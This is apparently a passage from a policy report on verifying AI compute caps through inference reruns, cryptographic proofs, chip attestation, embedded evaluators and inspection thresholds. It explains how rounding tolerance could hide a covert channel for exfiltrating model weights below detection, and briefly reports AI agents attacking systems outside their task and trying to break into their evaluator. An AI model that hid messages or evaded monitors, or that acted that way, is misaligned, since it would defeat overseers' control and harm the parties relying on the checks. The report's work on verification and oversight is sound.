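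Exact reruns can also reveal some hidden work. If an operator secretly adds its own requests to a batch of customers' requests, the larger batch may change how the chip rounds the customers' results, so they won't match a rerun with the reported batch size. This check can miss hidden requests because some batch sizes give identical results. In Cankaya's tests, batch size also stopped affecting the prompt-reading phase when prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. He cites an average prompt length of about 5,400 tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with many models. For a prompt of that length, the evidence would have to come from the phase in which the model generates its answer.

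Some developers now use software that gives the same result regardless of batch size. This makes reruns easier but removes the evidence of extra requests. Cankaya suggests that a rule could require software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

Checking a sample of inference takes little compute. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in about three hours. If 0.1% of the records were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the verifier gives requests that used more chip-hours a greater chance of selection, the sample would also be likely to include a false record when such records account for 0.1% of the customer-service hours. At the example facility, that share of the hours is enough for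 only 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, far below a cap of 10²⁴.

With a fixed cap, the verifier needs more snapshots at a larger facility, because a violation is a smaller percentage of the facility's work. In the earlier training example, a 95% chance of catching the violation takes 45 snapshots at the 50,000-chip facility, but would take about 510 at a facility with 555,000 chips. Cankaya's claim that the sample size doesn't depend on how much work the operator does applies when the verifier wants to catch a fixed percentage of false records.

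### What the remaining tolerance can hide

If a verifier accepts small differences between the original and the rerun, an operator can use them to send a message. Wherever rounding could have produced either of two tokens, the operator can choose the one that encodes the message. The answers look normal, but anyone who knows the code can read the message.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, as a way to steal a model's weights from a server. The network-tap paper uses its results to estimate how much information could still get out. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. With the checks in place, a token can carry less than 0.5% of that, or about 0.1 bits.

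In the paper's worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second and the operator controls every answer. At a tenth of a bit per token, the hidden channel could then carry 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. If half the chips at the example facility produced tokens at that rate, they could send out 5 megabits a second. A forbidden model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than four days.

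*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that a verifier can apply after every response. However long the verifier continues, the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The test quickly caught operators who didn't know the shared seed. Some operators who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for at least 250 responses.

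At 0.03 bits per token and 600 tokens a response, 250 responses could carry 4,500 bits, enough for several encryption keys. Sending out the 200-billion-parameter model would take about 90 billion responses. A verifier might well detect the operator long before the transfer finished, though the experiment doesn't show this. Exact reruns would close this channel. An operator could still send messages by faking breakdowns, but the network-tap paper estimates these would carry only about 1,000 bits a day at a facility with 200,000 chips.

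Slow channels matter because an operator could run a forbidden model inside the building and send out only short, valuable answers. The network-tap paper accepts this risk and says other methods are needed to check how the operator uses its chips.

### Cryptographic proof with FlashProve

Rerunning inference requires the operator to put its model on a cluster that the verifier also trusts. A cryptographic proof avoids this because it lets the operator show, without giving anyone the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Until recently, generating these proofs was far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

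On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster open-source prototype. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains how it works. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then produces a proof for each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof. If the answer came from a different model, the check fails.

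Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes, and one preparation covers about 16 million requests.

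Producing the proofs still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If the example facility uses 25,000 chips to serve customers, proving every answer would take at least another 1.75 million chips. But the verifier only needs proofs for a random sample of answers. Proofs for 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 a little over eight hours, and checking them would take about 15 hours. The operator would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove.

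The limits on what FlashProve can prove are therefore a bigger obstacle than its cost. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the average request in the OpenRouter figures has about 6,000. It works only on models that use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and it proves the outputs of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and never chooses tokens at random. An operator that serves the model another way might give a customer a different answer from the one it can prove. The proof also reveals the model's structure, and the time taken to produce it could leak information about the weights.

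Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formal mathematical description and working code match, so someone still has to check that by hand. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says there are no current plans to use the system at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that a company serves only approved models. That would help with the part of a compute cap that covers serving customers. It would be less useful for reinforcement learning, because the weights keep changing and the operator would need a new fingerprint, with another 39 minutes of preparation, for each version it wanted to prove.

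### Hardware that signs its own records

A chip can also produce evidence about its own work, a process called attestation. As in the location tests, the chip signs a fresh random number with its secret key. It also includes a hash of its firmware, which it calculates when it starts. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

If the approved firmware also signs the chip's telemetry, the operator can't change the readings afterwards without invalidating the signature. But the chip has to refuse older firmware, because the operator could otherwise install a version the manufacturer approved before logging existed. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could cooperate with the operator and build in a way to switch off the logging, which is a serious concern when a government influences its own chip industry.

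Some of this technology is already on sale as confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it and lets the machine attest to what software it is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing is available on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and can already support claims about less sensitive work at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive work, the Initiative expects that data centres would need to invest seriously in security. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, such features can in practice prove that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. Companies have their own reasons to want these features. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

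Attestation has to work across thousands of chips to verify a compute cap, because attestation from one chip can't show how large a training run is. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet support jobs that use several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

In the full design that Petrie and colleagues propose, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each AI chip or small group of chips would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small, tamper-proof guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it and exchange signed messages with other guarantee processors. Together, the processors could confirm that nobody had ever used more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model on a given set of chips.

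The guarantee processor could also enforce the cap by stopping a run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might require new firmware about every three months and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. Whoever controls the updates could then disable the chips, so rival states would have to agree on who controls them. One option is to require several governments to approve the updates.

All of this is a design, as is the firmware in Shavit's scheme. Neither would cover chips already in use unless someone could add the hardware to them. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs.

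### Can the operator open the box?

The operator has the chips in its own building and can spend months trying to open them. Shavit says hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and its controls on firmware, so he doesn't rely on signatures alone. Most physical attacks leave damage that would be very hard to hide, and an inspector could find it later, especially if the chip's packaging shows tampering. The inspector only has to examine enough chips to find one from each large run.

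Petrie and colleagues would have the enclosure erase the secret keys as soon as its sensors detected an attempt to get in, so that the chip could no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. This is a stronger defence than packaging that only shows damage, but false alarms would be expensive. If 0.1% of the enclosures at the example facility went off by mistake each year (an invented rate), the operator would lose 50 chips a year.

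An attacker may also be able to tamper with a chip before anyone seals the box. In a 2026 survey cited by the network-tap paper, Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Such an opponent might hide a change in the circuits or substitute part of the chip, and a software update can't fix that after the chip is installed. This is one reason the tap design uses optical splitters, which both sides can inspect, instead of a processor that both would have to trust.

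There is little direct evidence on how well a sealed AI chip would resist attack. Getting it would require a test in which specialists have several finished devices, plenty of time and permission to destroy them, and then publish how often they got in without setting off the alarm. No such test of a complete guarantee-processor enclosure appears to have been published. Until one is, a domestic regulator might reasonably accept signed records alongside surprise inspections. In a treaty between rival states, signed records would be better for choosing which chips to inspect than for proving compliance.

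### True records can still be incomplete

If the verifier reruns 3,200 customer requests and all the training segments it has chosen, and everything matches, that would be good evidence that the declared work took place. But it wouldn't show what the operator did with the 5.4 million chip-hours left over in the example accounts.

Shavit similarly points out that if companies voluntarily published hashed transcripts of their large runs, this wouldn't prove that they hadn't also trained other models. A FlashProve proof has the same limitation, because it shows which model produced an answer but not which chip did the work or what else that chip was doing. Guarantee processors would come closest to solving the problem, since they would record everything on their own chips, but they couldn't detect work on chips without them.

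The verifier therefore has to account for the chip-hours as well as check the records. Reruns can help by independently measuring how long the work takes. If the operator reports ten chip-hours for a set of requests and the trusted cluster needs only six on the same type of chip, the verifier can ask what happened to the other four. This should work fairly well for inference, which runs on small groups of chips. It is harder for training, because a job on thousands of chips loses time to breakdowns and communication that a small cluster won't reproduce.

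## Staff, research and know-how that serve both sides of the cap

A company can account for every chip-hour and still defeat the purpose of a cap, because its researchers may find ways to build a more capable model with the same compute. The engineers who keep a chatbot running have most of the skills this takes. If the company set aside a tenth of the 50,000-chip facility for experiments, it could run 17 a day of 10²² FLOP each. Each experiment would use a thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap, but the company might learn enough from them together to train a much better model without exceeding the cap.

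### What a fixed cap permits after two years

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year. A run at the cap then produces a model that would take more compute to train with today's methods:

equivalent compute today = cap × (yearly factor)^years.

Published estimates of the factor include 3, 6 and 16, and others fall outside that range. The table shows what each would mean for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

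| Yearly factor | What a run at the cap would equal today | Cap needed to hold capability steady | H100s for a secret 100-day run at that lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 80 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²² | 11 |

Sacks put today's leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. A company that never broke the cap would overtake them in under two years at a factor of 16, or in a little over four years at a factor of 3.

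Regulators could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but smaller violations are harder to detect. Eleven H100s are fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone run unmonitored. Regulators would also have to guess how fast to lower it. If they lowered the cap by a factor of 3 each year and the true figure was 6, a run at the cap after two years would be worth four times what they intended.

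These factors describe an industry that could test its ideas at any scale, and a cap might slow it down. But a capped company wouldn't have to invent everything itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways developers with little compute can use it more efficiently, all of them open to a capped company: find better algorithms and data faster than their rivals, copy the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, for example to generate training data.

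More efficient methods also help everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an "access effect", by which more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, from a "performance effect", by which each developer can achieve more with the compute it has. A per-model cap limits the performance effect for the largest companies, because they can't put more compute into a run. It doesn't limit the access effect, so inspectors would have more and more developers to watch.

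### Methods that pile up under a cap

Lifland uses "software overhang" to mean the unused methods that build up when a rule delays large training runs but doesn't restrict research. He worries about a burst of progress when the runs go ahead. He also worries that, before then, China could steal the methods or they could spread in other ways.

A per-model cap should build up less unused progress than a ban on new runs would, because the company can use many of its new methods in models under the cap. Capabilities could still jump sharply when the cap ends. Suppose a 10²⁵ FLOP cap ends after two years in which methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, and the company immediately trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. That model would equal one trained with 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the methods available when the cap began. The company's last legal model would have equalled 9 × 10²⁵, so nobody would have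 had a chance to test a model in that hundredfold gap.

One possible reply is that research itself needs compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of compute for experiments limits research output, and that AI researchers would have to share the same chips. It guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. (Anthropic's own accounts show a much smaller share going to customers.)

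But this doesn't help a per-model cap. On those figures, a company barred from using the 30% for a large run could put it into experiments and run four times as many. If compute does limit research, that better supports Lifland's conclusion that a rule should cap research compute as well.

The stored methods may also be less useful than they seem, because some methods that improve a small model do nothing for a large one, and a company under a cap can't find out which ones. It would have to test them after the cap ended, which would spread the jump over a longer period. There seems to be no good estimate of how much difference this would make.

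How far unused methods would spread is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from sources such as blog posts, stolen secrets and party conversations in San Francisco. If a cap left American research untouched, they would keep getting ideas from it. ChinaTalk thinks that restricting the inputs to American research would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

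### Deciding which research advances capabilities

Limiting research requires a way to classify it. Dean and Larsen count a project as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. Research with minimal effects on capabilities goes into a separate category. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but say the exact wording matters little as long as nothing in the second category can have large effects on capabilities.

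Two invented projects show how hard this is to apply.

**A tool that traces behaviour to training data.** A safety team wants to know why a model deceives its users, so it builds a program that finds the training examples most responsible. Using the program to explain a failure in a finished model looks like non-capabilities research. But the same program could find the examples that taught the model mathematics, and the company could then collect more like them. That would be data filtering, one of Dean and Larsen's main examples of capabilities work. The code may be identical, so the inspector has to find out how the company used the results. If a later training job used them to improve the model's mathematics, the work counts as capabilities work.

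**More efficient text generation.** Engineers find a method that halves the operations needed to generate each token. They want to serve the company's customers with fewer chips, not build a better model. But in the earlier reinforcement learning example, generating ten attempts and training on one took 26 FLOP per parameter for each token trained on, including 20 for generation. The new method cuts the total to 16, so a run at the cap could include about 1.6 times as much training. This makes the project capabilities work by Dean and Larsen's definition. The company could ask for an exemption and promise to keep the method out of its training code, but its researchers would still know how the method worked.

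The second project suggests that a strict definition would cover a lot of ordinary product engineering, while a loose one would exempt work that yields efficiency gains worth months of progress. The strict definition seems better for a cap on research compute, since the company can still do the work and only has to count it. But safety researchers would then compete with everyone else for the same allowance.

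Dean and Larsen's random sample of 30 project descriptions wouldn't catch many mistakes of this kind, because projects that use more compute are more likely to be picked. Under the assumptions that gave a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP an 84% chance of appearing in the sample, an experiment of 10²² FLOP would have about an 11% chance, and one of 10²¹ about 1%. A second sample of 30 could give every project the same chance regardless of size, which would be 6% if there were 500 projects.

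One way to avoid sorting research into permitted and prohibited is to stop nearly all of it. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government might enforce this pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. An auditor would still have to separate customers' work from the company's own, but wouldn't have to judge what an experiment was for. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop safety experiments that involve training.

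### What staff and project records can show

An accurate project description can leave out why the company wanted the project, but the people who worked on it usually know. AI companies have already let some outsiders question their staff. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

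If 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a forbidden project, 30 random interviews have about a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and that person may lie. Inspectors would do better to start from the workload log, which lists the owner of each research job, and interview people on the same project separately. They can then compare the answers with plans, code changes and results written at the time. An operator can prepare staff for an interview, but inventing a year of consistent project records is much harder.

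Staffing data is weaker evidence but easy to collect. The Institute for Progress wants any slowdown to move talent as well as compute away from the riskiest research. Suppose a company reports that capabilities research has fallen from 64% of its compute to 19%. If its pretraining team is the same size and still hiring, inspectors should ask what its members now do. They might be developing methods using very few chips, which would be legal under most caps but would add to the overhang.

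Inspectors could also look for signs that research is speeding up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's claims about automated research rested partly on a staff survey about using its models and on internal monitoring for acceleration. The report only summarised the survey results. Under a cap, inspectors would want to write the questions themselves and see the individual answers.

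Staff also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen will be more cautious about answering an inspector's questions.

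A cap would need a law that lets staff give inspectors confidential information and forbids employers from punishing them for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that Congress pass whistleblower protections, along with rules on risk management and incident reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protections might win enough votes to override a presidential veto, but isn't sure. Legal protection would help most in a country with independent courts and would do little for a scientist in a rival state's secret programme.

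### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working in the company's offices could learn much of this without waiting for a formal interview. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

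Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture looks like a clear example of an evaluator that does.

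The arrangement with METR is more independent. By mid-October, six METR employees had offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Anthropic staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

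If that last exclusion covers the number of parameters, evaluators checking a compute cap couldn't estimate a run's FLOP from the model and would have to rely on the chip records. Anthropic also gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can receive source code, training data and saved versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short (Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks), the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None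 of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published as fact, but it also lets the company keep a single witness's accurate account out of a report. Such a term would be especially awkward for an inspector enforcing a cap, who should be able to take that account to the regulator without the company's agreement.

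In early December, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks voluntary access falls short because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

These arrangements mostly cover how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none of the published descriptions includes adding up FLOP. The same access would still help verify a cap, because an evaluator who sat in on planning meetings would hear why a project began and what the company hoped to do with it, which the workload log doesn't record.

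### AI agents as research staff

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, now do some of the research. Dean and Larsen's log treats them somewhat like employees. It links each research job to any agent that started it and any agents the job started, and it usually keeps transcripts of internal inference. An inspector could trace a suspicious job back, agent by agent, to the person who started the work.

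Research by AI agents is in some ways easier to inspect than research by people. Two people can work out a new training method in conversation and leave no record, but agents run on chips, so their work appears in the compute accounts. Suppose 10,000 agents use a model with 200 billion parameters and each generates 50 tokens a second. At 10% utilisation they would occupy about 2,000 H100s, or 4% of the example facility. The verifier could also rerun a sample of the agents' transcripts, as it does with customers' requests, to confirm that they are genuine.

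But those agents would write about 43 billion tokens a day, which no team of inspectors could read. Software would have to do most of the reading, and it would have all the same difficulties in sorting research. The transcripts also might not show what an agent was trying to do. One claim Apollo is testing at OpenAI is that anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Until such tests give good results, it would be unwise to rely on transcripts to reveal an agent's aims.

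Agents also do things nobody asked for. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task and tried to break into the one evaluating them. A log that relied on agents to report their own jobs would therefore be a poor basis for accounts. The software that assigns chips to jobs should create the log entries, and agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

Replacing staff with agents would also mean fewer potential informants. In the earlier example of a secret site that 50 people knew about, the chance of at least one report in a year was 64%. If agents did most of the work and only five people knew, that chance would be about 10%.

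### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with knowledge that has both permitted and forbidden uses. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access, a state must report the nature and location of its government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work uses no nuclear material. For private research, the requirement covers only the most sensitive subjects, such as uranium enrichment. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

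A similar declaration for AI might require each company to describe its work on making training more efficient, however few chips it used. Inspectors could compare the declaration with the company's hiring, published papers and workload log. But they would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because a centrifuge project needs specialised parts and a workshop, while a new training method may need only a few researchers and a small share of a cluster the company already has. The exemption for theory would also exclude more of the important work in AI than it does in nuclear research.

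A right to interview people may achieve little, as inspectors found in Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them private access to anyone they wanted to question, inside or outside the country. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, said that by March 2003 his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on its terms. Many had wanted an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room.

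After the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, so the scientists who had denied that any existed were apparently telling the truth. The inspectors had no good way of knowing that, because frightened witnesses would have given the same answers if the weapons had been real. Inspectors had learned far more in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. AI inspectors should probably expect interviews in a rival state to add little unless they lead to records that someone can check.

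### Free inquiry and trade secrets

Inspecting research has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Scientists often can't say in advance what an experiment will be good for, so a rule that depends on its effects may make them avoid any work that might break it, including safety work like the data-tracing tool. Extending the rule to publications would be worse. A university paper on a better training method raises what every capped run can achieve, but banning the paper would restrict speech, and other researchers might find the method anyway.

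A limit on research compute is easier to defend because it restricts the use of chips and leaves people free to think, talk and publish. It also doesn't cover theory or very small experiments, so some progress would continue under the cap. This seems acceptable in a domestic law, provided the regulator reviews the cap often enough to account for that progress.

Trade secrets are harder, because the facts an inspector needs may be the ones a company most wants to keep secret. Fist and colleagues think the problem is manageable for general information about AI progress, since the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of it already. They point out that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020. But they don't recommend a law requiring companies to publish the science, and they accept that some recent breakthroughs may be unsuitable for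 publication.

A domestic inspector can examine such secrets under a duty of confidentiality. Under a treaty, an inspector from the rival state could take home a method that cuts training compute by a factor of three. That is a year's progress at the lowest rate in the table, and the disclosure could not be undone. Rival states would therefore do better to ask staff only narrow factual questions, such as who started a job and which weights it used, and let each country's own regulator judge the purpose of research. The treaty would then have no independent check on how quickly methods were improving, so the two sides would have to set the cap low enough to allow for undetected improvements.

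## Conducting an inspection and settling a suspicion

If a facility leaves 11% of its chip-hours unexplained, an inspector can't judge how worrying that is without knowing what the figure usually is and whether all the instruments were working. Most of an inspector's work therefore happens before anyone suspects a violation.

### Before the first alarm

An inspection starts with a baseline declaration. Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its large clusters, including how their chips are connected, and would update it at least every 90 days. Each country would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would want a floor plan, a wiring plan and a list of the racks that serve customers, preferably before the building is finished. States already have to send the IAEA preliminary information on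 a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build one.

On the first visit, inspectors compare the building with the declaration. They check a sample of serial numbers, trace cables, and measure the rooms to make sure no wall hides another cluster. They also watch the operator run known work to learn what normal power readings and accounts look like at this site.

Next, they install instruments. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides watch the doors through which chips enter and leave, and that inspectors put their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. They think states could set up the door monitoring in under two years. There is a good precedent for watching doors. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did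 the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Watching the doors is less useful at a data centre, because a forbidden model, unlike a missile, can leave over a cable or be used without leaving at all.

The routine checks come next, and consist of regular accounts, reruns of randomly chosen work, and unannounced visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Staffing would also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

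Inspectors should also ask whether the declared work makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Even if the company's records are all in order, inspectors should still ask who wanted the forecasts.

### How much, how likely and how soon

A verifier has to decide in advance what its inspections should be able to find. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals in 1977 for how much missing material inspections should be able to detect, how quickly they should detect it, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm.

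The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly how much material someone would need to make a nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The last column gives the goals as Cochran reported them in 2005.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
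|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran finds the first row puzzling, because a state could finish the parts weeks before the deadline for detecting that the metal was gone. He also argues that even a detection time of 7 to 10 days leaves no time for diplomacy. The numbers were planning guidelines, and he says inspections were less frequent than the goals implied.

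Under a compute cap, the natural significant quantity is the amount of compute that would break the cap. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 7 million H100 hours. The conversion time is how long a secret run would take to use that much compute, which depends on how many of the facility's 50,000 chips it runs on.

| Share of the facility | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
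|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 5% | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |

A shared facility has an advantage here. An operator that put every chip on a secret run would cut off its customers, who would complain within minutes. The smaller shares are more realistic, and they give inspectors more time:

longest gap between checks = time to reach the cap − time to investigate and act.

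Suppose the investigation and the response take 25 days. If a developer used 10% of the chips for a prohibited run, accounts every 33 days would be frequent enough to stop the run before it reached a cap of 10²⁵. The run would reach a cap of 10²⁴ in 6 days, so no inspection schedule could stop it in time. The verifier would need equipment that prevents such runs or halts them automatically. Late detection could still lead to punishment, but by then the developer could have copied the model.

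The two probabilities pull against each other. An honest facility's remainder varies from one period to the next, and inspectors can call its standard deviation σ. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest periods and want to catch a hidden run 95% of the time, then

smallest detectable run ≈ 1.64σ + 1.64σ ≈ 3.3σ.

The first 1.64σ keeps most honest variation below the alarm line. The second allows for periods when the variation happens to hide part of the run. (The formula assumes that the variation follows a bell curve.)

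If a cheat might split a violation between two methods, the detection target should be half the significant quantity, or 3.5 million chip-hours a quarter. That is 3.2% of the example facility's hours, so σ can be at most about 1% of them. Under a cap of 10²⁴, σ can be at most 0.1%. Dean and Larsen hope for an error of 6% in audited accounts, which is well above both limits, but an alarm that responds to changes can be more sensitive than the accounts because an error that repeats every month doesn't set it off. A hidden run that was already going when inspectors set the baseline doesn't set it off either, so they still need the remainder test, which treats every unexplained hour as forbidden.

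Nuclear material accounting has the same problem at large plants. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, Cochran puts the accounting error at 0.5% to 1% of what passes through them. He calculates that a state could divert a significant quantity from a large commercial plant in about a month without detection.

### One alarm from start to finish

The example facility is under a cap of 10²⁵, and all figures here are invented. Usually 5% of its hours are unexplained, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so inspectors have set the alarm at 6.6%.

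The latest accounts cover 28 days, in which the chips supplied 33.6 million chip-hours. The operator reports using 16.8 million to serve customers, but bills and reruns account for only 14.8 million. Adding the missing 2 million to the usual remainder of 1.7 million gives 3.7 million, or 11% of the total. That is enough for 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the cap. If all of it went to one run that continued at this rate, the run would exceed the cap on day 53, which leaves the inspectors 25 days.

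The inspectors should secure the evidence before they ask any questions, since a guilty operator who hears about the alarm can stop the run and delete it. An operator that has already handed over hashes of its logs can't change them unnoticed, but it could still clear the chips' memory. The inspectors therefore arrive unannounced and have a trusted machine compare the contents of 20 randomly chosen customer-service chips with the approved models. The machine reports only whether they match. The missing 2 million hours equal about 3,000 chips working full time, or 12% of the 25,000 that serve customers. If a secret run is active on that many chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%. A run that works only at night would escape a daytime check, so the inspectors repeat the check at several random times and find that every chip matches.

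Now they send the operator a request for explanation, with three days to reply. An innocent explanation should leave evidence of its own.

| Possible explanation | What else should be true | Result | Hours explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers sent longer prompts | Reruns of recent requests take longer too | Confirmed | 0.7 million |
| Chips waited for a peak in demand | Their power draw falls whenever requests do | Partly confirmed | 0.2 million |
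| The log failed for a while | Bills and network taps still show the requests | Confirmed | 0.3 million |
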